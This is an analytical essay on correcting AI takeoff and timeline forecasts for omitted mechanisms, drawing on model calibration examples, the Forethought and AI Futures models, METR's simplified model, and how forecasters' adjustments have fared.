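In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations above the estimate with 11 measurements and 6.6 above it with 91. More data averages out the noise but not the effect of friction, so the estimate stays wrong while its standard deviation shrinks. Each column's estimate also approaches a different wrong value, which is lowest where friction is strongest. The only estimate near the true value, 0.656, is there by luck, and it drops to 0.611 with 91 measurements.

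The obvious remedy is to add a discrepancy term, but the vague one that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan tried first made the estimate worse. It was a smooth curve of unknown shape, as likely to lie above zero as below it. With it, the estimate was 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61 (reproduced in Li and Xiong's *Physical Parameter Calibration*, 2022), both further from the true value of 0.65 than the 0.57 obtained by ignoring friction. The term did make the stated uncertainty much wider, and extra data no longer narrowed it around the wrong value, but the true value still fell outside the stated range.

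The vague discrepancy term fails because the data cannot separate the parameter θ from the discrepancy δ. A θ of 0.65 with losses from friction matches the machine's output perfectly, but so does a θ of 0.5 with unexplained extra output at low effort. Even with unlimited measurements, we would know exactly how much work the machine does at each level of effort in the range, but not how to divide it between θ and δ. The division depends on what the statistician assumed about δ beforehand.

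Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan therefore added some knowledge of friction to the model. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to slope downward at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638, within 2% of the true value.

Such precise conditions are hard to obtain, as Li and Xiong point out, but rougher knowledge also helps. Their own method gave 0.574 when they assumed only that the discrepancy averages zero over the whole range, and 0.629 when they assumed that it averages zero up to an effort of 1, where friction is weak. Results were similar for a falling ball and a model that ignores air resistance. The true gravitational acceleration in that example is 10, and the best-fitting value is 7.4. With 61 measurements, assuming that air resistance has no average effect in the first half-second, when the ball is still slow, gave 8.9.

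Knowing the shape helps less beyond the range of the data. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's measurements stop at an effort of 4. Even with the vague term, predictions at 1.5 are good and improve with more data. At an effort of 6, more data doesn't help, and predictions get worse further out. The better information about friction makes it more likely that both θ and the extrapolation are right, but knowing that friction grows between 0.5 and 1.5 isn't enough to predict it at 20. O'Hagan calls the knowledge needed for extrapolation "seriously challenging" to get. Takeoff forecasts need such knowledge too, because nobody has data on research by millions of AI systems.

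### What happens when someone deducts friction twice

Imagine an engineer who has the fitted value of 0.565, learns that the model ignores friction, and deducts the correct friction loss from the model's output. The machine's formula gives these results:

| Effort | True output | Fitted model | Fitted model with friction deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.47 |
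| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 2.61 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | 5.65 |

The deduction makes the output 13% too low at every level of effort, because 0.565 is 13% below 0.65. Without the deduction, the model is almost exactly right at an effort of 3, 13% too high at 6 and 74% too high at 20. So the engineer should leave the output alone when predicting for conditions like those in the data. Far outside those conditions, deducting friction twice is better than leaving the output alone, but the engineer can get the right answer by restoring θ to 0.65 and then deducting friction once.

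When a model has two parameters, correcting only one can make a prediction worse. O'Hagan's other example models an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does, using a heating rate and a cooling rate. Fitting the model to readings from both phases gives a heating rate of 12.8 instead of the true 10, yet the fitted model predicts a maximum temperature of 11.9, close to the real 12.2. Correcting the heating rate but keeping the fitted cooling rate lowers the predicted maximum to about 9.2, because the wrong heating rate had been compensating for a fault elsewhere in the model.

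When O'Hagan used only readings from before the peak, the model's estimate of the peak time was 5.0, give or take 0.5, but the real peak is at 2.2.

### How Davidson and Houlden get from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden started from the measured value of 1.4 for r and made five changes, which raised the estimate to 4 before bringing it down to the Forethought paper's median of 1.2.

1. They start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.
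2. Training efficiency understates the benefit of better software. A company can use the saving to train a more capable AI, which is worth more to research than extra copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, which raises r to 2.8.
3. The vision data also omits improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. For these they multiply by 1.45, which gives 4.
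4. Researchers in the past had more computing power for experiments every year, but in the Forethought scenario the supply stays constant. Davidson and Houlden reduce r to 3. They keep the cut small because the largest models grew along with the computing power, so researchers could not run more experiments at that scale.
5. Growing hardware also let researchers look for algorithms that work only at sizes nobody had tried before, where easy discoveries were still waiting. OpenAI measured the computation needed to reach one fixed level of image recognition, which excludes most of this benefit, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's figure was 9 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.
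6. Returns should get worse as software approaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden put about 10 orders of magnitude away. They expect software to cover about three of those ten by 2030, which removes 0.5 and leaves 1.2.

The two increases correct omissions in the data, since better capabilities and later improvements were already happening when Epoch AI took its measurements. The three reductions adjust for differences between past conditions and those in the scenario. Step 5 resembles Li and Xiong's falling-ball trick because both rely on the part of the record that the missing factor affected least.

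The last reduction may be slightly too large. Davidson and Houlden place the limits about 14 orders of magnitude away, instead of 10, in the version of their model that starts from today's AI. With that distance, r would end at 1.3.

### How much depends on each step

Removing a reduction can only raise r, so r stays above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. Removing the increases as well is more informative. The table treats the last step as a 30% cut because it lowers r in proportion to its previous value.

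| Change removed | Type | r without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2 |
| More capable AI (× 2) | Omission from the data | 0.6 |
| Improvements after training (× 1.45) | Omission from the data | 0.8 |
| No growth in experiment compute (× 0.75) | Change of conditions | 1.6 |
| No new hardware scales (× 0.56) | Change of conditions | 2.1 |
| Worse returns by 2030 (× 0.7) | Change of conditions | 1.7 |

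Without either increase, progress would slow down after full automation. A much smaller change is enough to reach the threshold. If Davidson and Houlden had used the 1.7 from machine-learning experiments in step 2 instead of rounding up towards the human studies, r would be 1.0. If they had used 2.5, r would be 1.5.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency gains alone, leaving out improved capabilities, and get a value between 1 and 2. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But their estimate does not include the three reductions for changed conditions. If those reductions apply here too, the range falls to between 0.3 and 0.6, and the case for acceleration depends on counting improved capabilities.

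The reduction for experiment compute deserves the most suspicion, because it is the closest equivalent of friction in the simple machine. Epoch AI's 1.4 credits researchers with all the progress, including the part that came from their growing supply of computers. Davidson and Houlden's own equations show how large that part could be. When everything grows steadily, and labour and compute have equal weight as in their median case:

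measured r = true r × (1 + growth rate of compute ÷ growth rate of researchers)

If the compute that matters for research grew as fast as the number of researchers, the measured r would be twice the true one. The cut from 4 to 3 implies that this compute grew only a third as fast. Halving r at that step instead would give a final value of 0.8. Whitfill and Wu found that AI companies' research compute per employee rose steeply, so if all of that compute counts, and computer vision followed the same pattern, the true r would be lower still. If only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and the number of these experiments hasn't grown, r needs no deduction at that step and its final value would be 1.6. The same assumption about experiment size implies a tighter compute bottleneck in the future, so a sceptic who uses it to argue for that bottleneck has to accept a higher r from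 past data.

The range that Davidson and Houlden use for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, covers all these alternatives and puts about 40% of the probability below 1. Five independent steps, each uncertain by a factor of 1.3, would give a range about as wide. A forecaster who runs the model with the full range has already allowed for the uncertainty in the chain of steps and shouldn't widen the output again for the same reason.

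### Choosing between the parameter and the output

A forecaster can decide where a correction belongs by asking whether the omitted factor affected the past data and whether it will be equally strong during takeoff.

| In the past data | During takeoff | What to correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Equally strong | Neither | Research teams duplicating each other's work |
| Present | Weaker, stronger or gone | The parameter | Growth in experiment compute |
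| Absent | Present | The output | Long pauses for safety checks |

The 1.4 estimate already reflects duplicated work, because the vision researchers whose results it is based on repeated each other's experiments. It needs no correction for duplication if AI researchers duplicate each other's work about as much as those humans did. If they duplicate more because AI systems are more alike than people, only the extra duplication needs a correction.

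An easy mistake is to change one of the constants that determine r without adjusting the others. In the Forethought model, r = λα/β, with median values of 0.6 for λ (waste in parallel research), 0.5 for α (the weight of labour) and 0.25 for β (how quickly improvements get harder to find). Suppose a critic argues that research has always been more wasteful and lowers λ to 0.4. If nothing else changes, r falls to 0.8 and progress slows down. But the model then no longer fits the known rate of past software improvement, which already reflects that waste. To restore the fit, β has to fall to about 0.17, which puts r back at 1.2. Davidson and Houlden avoid the mistake by sampling r directly, because r is what the data measures, and letting β adjust.

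A change to r should be made in the model rather than by multiplying takeoff time by a single correction factor, because the right factor depends on the number of doublings. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the first doubling of software takes 11 days. With r held constant for simplicity, ten doublings take about 98 days at an r of 1.2 and 230 days at 0.6, a factor of 2.3. Twenty doublings take 167 days at 1.2 and about three years at 0.6, a factor of 7. Applying the factor for a short takeoff to a long one would therefore correct far too little.

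Long safety pauses, by contrast, have had no effect on r, because the vision data contains none. Lowering r to represent a three-month pause would slow every later doubling, but the pause only adds three months.

Experiment compute is the easiest omission to count twice because it could go in either place. A moderately tight bottleneck would cut r from 1.2 to about 0.5 by the time labour has grown a thousandfold. But the 1.2 already includes a one-quarter reduction that Davidson and Houlden made because experiment compute stops growing. A forecaster who wants to use the tighter bottleneck should undo that reduction, which raises r to 1.6, and then apply the bottleneck, which lowers it to about 0.6. If it isn't clear how much of an omission a parameter already accounts for, the forecaster can calculate takeoff time with the full correction and with none, and treat the two results as the ends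 of a range.

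## Adding the missing mechanism and running the model again

Multiplying together a correction factor for each omission gives the right result only if each omission would lengthen takeoff by the same proportion whether or not the others existed, and many would not. The one-sided correction does this multiplication implicitly when it adds up discrepancies, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers they represent. The alternative is to add the missing mechanism to the model and run it again. Modellers have done this several times since 2023, and the estimate has not always moved in the direction that the list of omissions suggested.

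### Overlap, addition and compounding

Multiplying the correction factors for two limits on the same step overcorrects, because the limits overlap. Suppose a model has AI research running at 30 times today's pace. A shortage of experiment compute alone would hold it to 10 times, a correction factor of 3, and a rule that a person must approve every experiment would alone hold it to 15 times, a factor of 2. Multiplying the factors gives 6, which implies a pace of only 5 times today's. But if the chips can run only ten times as many experiments as today, the approvers can keep up, so the pace stays at 10 times and the combined factor is 3. Real limits are softer than these hard caps, so the true factor would probably be somewhat higher, but still well short of 6.

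When steps run one after another, delays at different steps add rather than multiply. A 12-month takeoff might consist of six months of research, three of training and three of testing. If correcting one omission triples the research time, the takeoff stretches to 24 months, a factor of 2. If correcting another makes training take five times as long, that alone also gives 24 months. With both corrections, the steps take 18, 15 and 3 months, or 36 in total, whereas multiplying the two factors would give 48. The combined factor is 1 plus the amount by which each factor exceeds 1, which here is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

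Some effects multiply each other. In the Open Philanthropy report, for example, Davidson has AI automation multiply the effect of rising investment. If investment and automation would each double the research effort going into chips on their own, together they quadruple it.

Feedback compounds. In Davidson and Houlden's Forethought model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r stays constant and there is no ceiling, the doubling times form a geometric series. Call the multiplier m. The first doubling takes 11.4 days at their median speed-up, so n doublings take:

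total time = 11.4 days × (1 − mⁿ)/(1 − m)

With p at 0.3, m is 0.966 when r is 1.2 and 1.053 when r is 0.8. At the lower r, the second doubling takes only 9% longer than the first, but the twentieth takes about five times as long.

| Doublings | Growth in software | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.8 | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 98 days | 146 days | 1.5 |
| 20 | About a million-fold | 167 days | 391 days | 2.3 |
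| 30 | About a billion-fold | 217 days | 803 days | 3.7 |

No single factor is right, because the factor depends on r. At an r of 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 11 months, so the factor has no upper limit unless there is a ceiling. At an r of 0.8, infinitely many doublings would take forever.

Two omissions in the same feedback loop can also have a combined effect larger than the product of their separate effects. For example, if each would cut r by a third, both together would take it from 1.2 to 0.53. Over 20 doublings, one cut alone gives a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the two separate effects gives about 5.4, but the series gives nearly 13 for both cuts together. Over ten doublings, multiplying gives 2.2 and the series gives 3.0.

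Multiplying the correction factors therefore overcorrects when two omissions limit the same step or delay separate steps, but undercorrects when both slow the same feedback loop. A long list of omissions will usually include all three cases, and it is hard to tell from the list whether the total correction will be too large or too small.

### What automation did to the 2023 estimate

In Davidson's 2023 work, a rough estimate of eight years rose to 12 when he added bottlenecks, then fell to five when he added automation. Someone who had only the eight-year figure and a list of the missing bottlenecks would have lengthened the estimate. They would have been right about the direction of the bottlenecks' effect, but they would have moved further from the full model's five years.

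Automation outweighed the bottlenecks because its effect grows throughout takeoff. As a simplified example, suppose the share of tasks that AI can do, x, rises evenly with the distance covered, from 20% to 100%, and automation multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − x), the smallest speedup the model allows. The time needed is then proportional to the integral of (1 − x) over that range, which is 0.32, compared with 0.8 without automation. This makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast, the same ratio as in Davidson's simulations. The close match is partly luck, since the full model also has diminishing returns to research and a separate budget for training runs.

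The same calculation shows how automation changes how much other omissions matter. If we divide the distance into four equal parts, each takes a quarter of the time without automation, so an obstacle that doubles the time for any one part lengthens takeoff by 25%. With automation, the first part takes 44% of the time and the last only 6%, so the same obstacle lengthens takeoff by 44% if it occurs in the first part and by 6% if it occurs in the last.

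The factor of 1.5 for the 2023 bottlenecks therefore comes from a model without automation. If Davidson had added automation first and the bottlenecks second, their factor might have been larger or smaller, depending on when in the takeoff the bottlenecks had the most effect. A forecaster who applies a factor from one model to another is assuming that it doesn't depend on which other mechanisms the model already includes.

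### An input that changes more than its name suggests

Changing an existing input is a much easier way to represent a missing mechanism than writing new code. But the input may be connected to other parts of the model, as one critic of the 2023 model found by reading and editing its code.

The Full Takeoff Model has one input for the computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and another for the gap between that and the computation needed for 20% of tasks. The code calculates the requirement for every other level of automation from these two inputs. With Davidson's best guesses, full automation takes 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms, and the gap is a factor of 10⁴, so 20% automation takes 10³². The requirement for 5% automation is the requirement for full automation divided by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7, or about 10^30.6.

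Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need far more reinforcement learning than the model allows for, but has no new opinion about easier ones. The natural change is to raise the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ and widen the gap to 10⁷, so that 20% automation still takes 10³². But this also lowers the requirement for 5% automation to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of what it was, even though the forecaster's view of the easiest tasks hasn't changed. In the model, investors recognise what AI could earn once it can do 6% of tasks. That now happens about two and a half years earlier, so spending on AI takes off sooner.

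With these inputs, the original code gives a takeoff of 8.6 years. The critic then edited the code so that changes to the hardest tasks no longer affected the easy ones, and this version gives 11 years. Davidson's best guess was five years, so the correction factor is about 1.7 with the original code and 2.2 with the edited code. The new inputs add six years in the edited code but only 3.6 in the original, where a formula that most users of the model would never have seen removes about 40% of the intended effect.

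The size of this problem depends on the change. The critic also tried the opposite case, in which a clever algorithm takes AI from 20% to full automation almost at once. In the edited version, full automation then came 3.4 years sooner than in the best-guess case, compared with a little over one year sooner in the original. Takeoff lasted nine or ten months in both versions.

Davidson's formula has some merit. If the tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below it may well be too, and the critic concedes that the edited code cannot represent this. The critic also concludes more broadly that it is premature to discuss which way a model's omissions bias it until someone has spelled out what its equations assume about the world. This goes too far for some omissions. A six-month pause, for example, makes takeoff longer, and we can work that out without the equations. But the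 warning is fair for omissions that a forecaster represents by changing a parameter, because the change may also affect something else in the model.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The *AI 2027* team published a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, meaning one that can do the work of an AI company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. This was a model of timelines, because the superhuman coder marks the start of takeoff in their scenario. They later replaced it with a more complete model and explained in unusual detail why the forecast changed.

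In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One version of the model projected the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and one of its curves made each doubling of that length take 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months. The doubling times form another geometric series, which never adds up to more than 45 months, however many doublings it contains. On this curve, AI would be able to complete coding tasks of any length before the end of 2029, however short the tasks it could do at the start. Another reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

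titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of its own forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The forecasters traced this largely to a bug in how the code filled in AI's contribution to research between the present and the superhuman coder. Fixing the bug moved the date about nine months later. With all the corrections that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, and a few of the forecasters' own, Lifland's median in this version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still rejected most of the critique, and said that they should have given the shrinking doubling times more weight, not less.

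The AI Futures Model of December 2025 put the superhuman coder about five years later than the original model had. With every input at its median, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the forecasters divided up the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the trend in task length | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years later |
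| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year later |

Part of the two years attributed to less help from AI came from another missing mechanism, diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would also improve twice as fast permanently. With diminishing returns, the extra effort uses up the easier improvements sooner, and the growth rate drifts back down unless effort keeps rising. The rest of the two years came from how the code estimated AI's help at intermediate stages. About half of that difference was due to the bug and half to a more pessimistic choice of method.

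A forecaster who read the original model in April 2025 and listed diminishing returns and experiment compute as omissions would have been right about the direction of both. But the two mechanisms account for between one and three of the five years. New inputs and a programming error account for the rest, and a list of missing mechanisms would not have included the error. Lifland had allowed for unknown flaws by setting his own forecast later than the model's.

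The median takeoff was longer in the new model, but 38% of the simulated takeoffs were still at least as fast as the old median. In the old model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improved. On their own, those multipliers would make ten doublings take eight times as long as before. But the new model, unlike the old one, also lets computing power grow, which keeps many of the slower takeoffs from stalling. Very fast and very slow takeoffs both became less likely, a change that no single correction factor would have produced.

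The new model's equations were more realistic, but its inputs were still uncertain. By the time AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came out, about three months after the new model, new evidence had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a similar milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028, undoing well over a year of the delay. Lifland's median had moved by a similar amount.

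A smaller correction later in 2026 surprisingly moved the AI Futures Project's forecast to a later date. The project had been treating the present rate of progress as if humans had achieved it without AI, so its old code had in effect counted AI's help twice. If AI is already speeding up research, effective compute must be growing faster than the forecasters had thought. Each unit must therefore contribute less to the observed improvement in capability, so the remaining improvement requires more units.

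### Retraining hardly changed the Forethought results

Davidson and Houlden added missing mechanisms to their model in two variants. These are the chances that a given amount of AI progress, measured at recent rates, happens within a year or within four months:

| Progress | Main version | With retraining | With a gradual boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| 10 years in one year | 17% | 19% | 32% |
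| 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

The retraining variant accounts for the time it takes to train new models. If researchers find better algorithms ten times as fast but each training run still takes three months, training time soon limits progress. Companies can avoid this by using some of their software gains to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. In the variant, training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software. If the pace doubled after every five doublings of software before this change, it doubles after every six with it.

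Adding the missing mechanism left the chances of very rapid progress about the same, though most people would expect them to fall, because the omission looks like one that overstates speed. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by two percentage points, but that is close to the noise, since Forethought gives 18% for the main version in one place and 17% in another.

The reason is that retraining also dampens slowdowns. When progress slows, a company can do longer training runs, which makes up for part of the slowdown. In the equations, retraining replaces x, the exponent p(1/r − 1) that governs how doubling times change, with x/(1 + |x|). This is closer to zero, so the pace changes less in either direction. With r held constant, retraining makes 20 doublings take 12% longer when r is 2.5, 1% longer when r is 1.2, and 4% less time when r is 0.8. In the full simulation, r falls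 towards zero as software nears its ceiling, so a run that begins by accelerating later slows down, and retraining's two effects partly cancel.

The AI Futures Project made a similar repair in 2026 and got a different result. When its forecasters simulated the leading company's training runs explicitly, takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for training time when they estimated the initial speed-up, so their variant only had to account for how the importance of training time changes. The AI Futures Model had not counted retraining time at all. A list of omissions could fairly have included "ignores retraining" for either model, even though Davidson and Houlden's needed almost no correction for it and the AI Futures Model needed a noticeable one.

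### A repair that made the explosion bigger

The gradual-boost variant is the clearest case of an omission whose effect seemed obvious but turned out to be the opposite. The main version of the Forethought model starts when AI takes over all AI research, and Forethought warns that this version overstates the explosion because it ignores the easy improvements already used up. The variant corrects this by starting with today's AI. AI's boost to research is 10% at first and climbs over five years to its full value, between 2 and 32 times.

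Adding the missing mechanism raised the estimated chance of ten years' progress in one year from 17% to 32%. A forecaster who had trusted the warning and lowered the 17% would have moved away from the authors' revised estimate.

Davidson and Houlden changed the inputs along with the mechanism, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mechanism's effect. They raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the software ceiling from 11 years of progress to 14. The change in r alone raises the chance that software progress starts out accelerating from 58% to 74%. Both changes suit the earlier starting point, but they presume that these more aggressive inputs explain the bigger explosion.

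They may well be right, but the published results can't show it. That would take at least one more run, with the gradual approach and the old inputs. Without it, we can't tell whether the 15-point rise came mostly from the inputs or whether the mechanism contributed a good part of it. The result does fit the idea that the main version's lower r had already accounted for the lost easy improvements, and perhaps overcorrected for them.

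These cases suggest a rough rule for guessing in advance which way an omission biases the estimate. The guesses were right when the omitted mechanism only slowed research and nothing else in the model accounted for it, as with the 2023 bottlenecks or experiment compute in *AI 2027*. They were wrong when an existing input already served as a proxy for the mechanism, or when the mechanism also had an effect in the opposite direction.

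### When another run is worth the work

Some corrections can be made directly to a model's outputs, without multiplying by a factor or building a new model. For his 2026 forecast with the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead adjusted each simulated takeoff, measured from the Automated Coder to AI that is at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive work. He suspected that real research has more steps that must happen in sequence than the model contains, so he gave each run a 25% chance of lasting at least six months. He also thought that automated chip research and production, which the model leaves out, would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he randomly assigned each run a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no limit.

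Under these rules, a three-month takeoff has a 25% chance of becoming a six-month one. A one-year takeoff never changes. An eight-year takeoff has a 50% chance of staying at eight years, a 25% chance of falling to five and a 25% chance of falling to two. The method takes a few lines of code and lets a forecaster correct both ends of the distribution without changing the middle. But it only works for omissions that limit the total length, and it can't show how a slower first year would affect the second.

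Running the model again with the missing mechanism included matters most when the mechanism is part of a feedback loop, because its correction factor then depends on how far takeoff goes and on what else is in the loop. Another reason to do it is that two large omissions affect the same step. If an omission is small or stands alone, a correction factor is good enough, since lengthening takeoff by 10% doesn't justify a week of programming when the plausible range runs from under a year to more than a decade.

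Sensitivity tests can show which missing mechanisms are most worth adding. Davidson varied each input of the 2023 model from its slowest to its fastest plausible value and ranked the effects on takeoff speed. The computation needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the gap between partial and full automation, then the penalty for parallel research and the returns to software research. Adding a mechanism that acts through one of these inputs can change the estimated takeoff speed a great deal.

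The same mechanism may hardly matter in another model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simplified relative of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. There, the relative importance of labour and compute in research has little effect on the predicted date because both are growing quickly. In Davidson and Houlden's model, which holds computing power fixed, it can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

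METR's sensitivity tests also show an interaction between two factors. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. Very steep diminishing returns alone would delay it only to about 2034, and a slow conversion of better AI into more automation would delay it past 2036 only at the far end of its range. Both together would be needed to push the date comfortably past 2036. Someone who tested them one at a time could easily conclude that neither mattered much.

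METR's model took about 15 hours to build and write up, so trying out a mechanism need not be a large project. Its broad conclusion was close to that of the far more complex model it simplifies, even though it leaves out superhuman research taste and full automation of research. But METR offers it only for timelines, and notes that superhuman research taste could make takeoff faster than the model implies. A simplification that is harmless for estimating timelines may therefore leave out what matters most for takeoff speed.

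Adding mechanisms also adds parameters, and modelers have to guess their values. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 available measurements of how long a coding task AI could complete. The curves matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 task length had gone to infinity on one and reached a few months on the other. METR makes a similar complaint about the AI Futures Model, in which a single parameter for how quickly the doublings of task length get easier or harder can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That is a shift of 21 years, compared with five for the whole reconstruction of the *AI 2027* model.

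titotal concludes that more complicated models are often worse ones. The forecasters reply that the alternative to modelling is intuition, and that intuition combined with a model beats intuition alone. Both points are compatible with a modest rule, which is to add a mechanism when there is better evidence about its parameters than about its overall effect. Experiment compute passes this test, if only barely, because companies' spending says something about it. A paradigm that only a superhuman AI could discover does not pass, and a wider distribution represents it better than an equation would. Davidson and Houlden apply a version of the rule to their own work. They doubt that more sophistication would change their conclusions much, because most of their uncertainty is about the values of the inputs.

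Before running the model again, a forecaster should write down the expected direction and size of the change, since almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. They should add the mechanism with all other inputs unchanged, then add any new inputs in a separate run. Four runs are enough to measure the interaction between two omissions, A and B: one with neither, one with A, one with B and one with both. If A alone multiplies the median takeoff by 1.5, B alone by 2 and both together by 2.2, the two overlap heavily, and multiplying their separate effects would wrongly give 3.

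## Checking whether such corrections have improved forecasts

A correction is worth making if the corrected forecast tends to be more accurate than the uncorrected one. No AI takeoff has finished, so nobody can yet check this for takeoff speed. But AI forecasters have been correcting their timelines for omissions and unknown flaws since 2025, and climate scientists and road and railway planners have made similar corrections for much longer.

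### Timelines that moved later, then earlier

Eli Lifland judged his first correction against a later forecast, since no superhuman coder existed. The *AI 2027* timelines model had given December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland put his own median at 2030 because he suspected that the model had flaws he hadn't found. For a while, this correction looked like a success. In December 2025 he and his colleagues replaced the model with one that gave later dates, and he wrote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that 2030 now looked more right than 2028.

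He then corrected the new model's forecast for the Automated Coder in the same direction, from late 2030 to mid-2032, again mostly because of unknown flaws and possible shortages of data. He thought unknown flaws should count for less this time because the new model was better tested. The two corrections were about equal in years, but the first multiplied the time remaining by roughly 1.4 and the second by roughly 1.3.

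Daniel Kokotajlo kept the median of his version of the model and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything, would still not exist in 2050. He intuitively expected faster progress than the model predicted, but thought this intuition was probably wrong. He also wanted to err toward later dates, which he considered more cautious, but some private information pointed to earlier ones.

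By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, slightly earlier than Lifland's date before his December correction. According to the AI Futures Project, they had learned that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These changes to the inputs were unrelated to the unknown flaws and data shortages behind Lifland's correction, but they were large enough to cancel it.

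Lifland repeated the correction in August 2026, in nearly the same words. Halstead also expected unknown flaws to delay the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project reports that he found the model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Less than three months later, METR estimated that research at Anthropic was moving faster than any of them had expected. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

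If they are right, Lifland's first correction was a mistake too. An AI that makes all human researchers obsolete can presumably also code, so a superhuman coder would arrive by 2027, and the original model's forecast of December 2028 would be closer than his forecast of 2030. The correction has therefore looked good one year and bad the next, although no superhuman coder has arrived to show which forecast was closer.

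The 2023 Full Takeoff Model's forecast has also turned out to be too slow. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated inputs the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. Counted from 2023, the predicted time to AGI falls from 17 years to between five and nine, which is 0.3 to 0.5 times the original. Lengthening the original forecast to allow for missing frictions would have moved it further from the updated one.

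### A correction towards the old trend

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders expected progress slightly too early. A reader who had taken their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

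Todd attributes many of his errors to an adjustment much like these corrections. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster for about a year, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the new trend and the old one. The new trend continued. In August 2025 he also predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

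Splitting the difference was reasonable, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. Todd's forecasts also aren't independent tests of that approach, because one burst of faster progress can make forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue wrong at the same time. Ten misses in the same year may therefore reflect only one or two surprises.

Corrections for slow adoption look better. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. A correction for deployment delays may therefore be accurate if takeoff is measured by economic growth, even if it is wrong when takeoff is measured by what AI can do.

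### Faster takeoff, with nothing to score

In the post where Lifland moved his forecast for the Automated Coder later, he also predicted a faster takeoff after it. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. If takeoff times are lognormally distributed, the correction cut the median from about 4.5 years to 2.1. That multiplies the takeoff time by about 0.5, although he had multiplied the wait for takeoff to begin by 1.3.

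Kokotajlo made a similar change by judgment, moving some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and he doubted that 2026 would bring much evidence about takeoff either way. Neither correction can be scored yet, because takeoff is measured from the arrival of the Automated Coder, which hasn't happened.

The *AI 2027* scenario offers a partial substitute, because it makes enough numerical predictions to compare its pace with actual progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on the measures used and how they are combined, which implies a takeoff of 13 to 17 months.

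A correction factor measured before takeoff is a poor guide to what happens once AI is doing the research, although a measured factor of 1.1 to 1.5 seems better than one based on intuition. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their calculation concerned the quantity that matters most for takeoff, whereas the earlier estimates had averaged many quantities, including revenue and benchmark scores.

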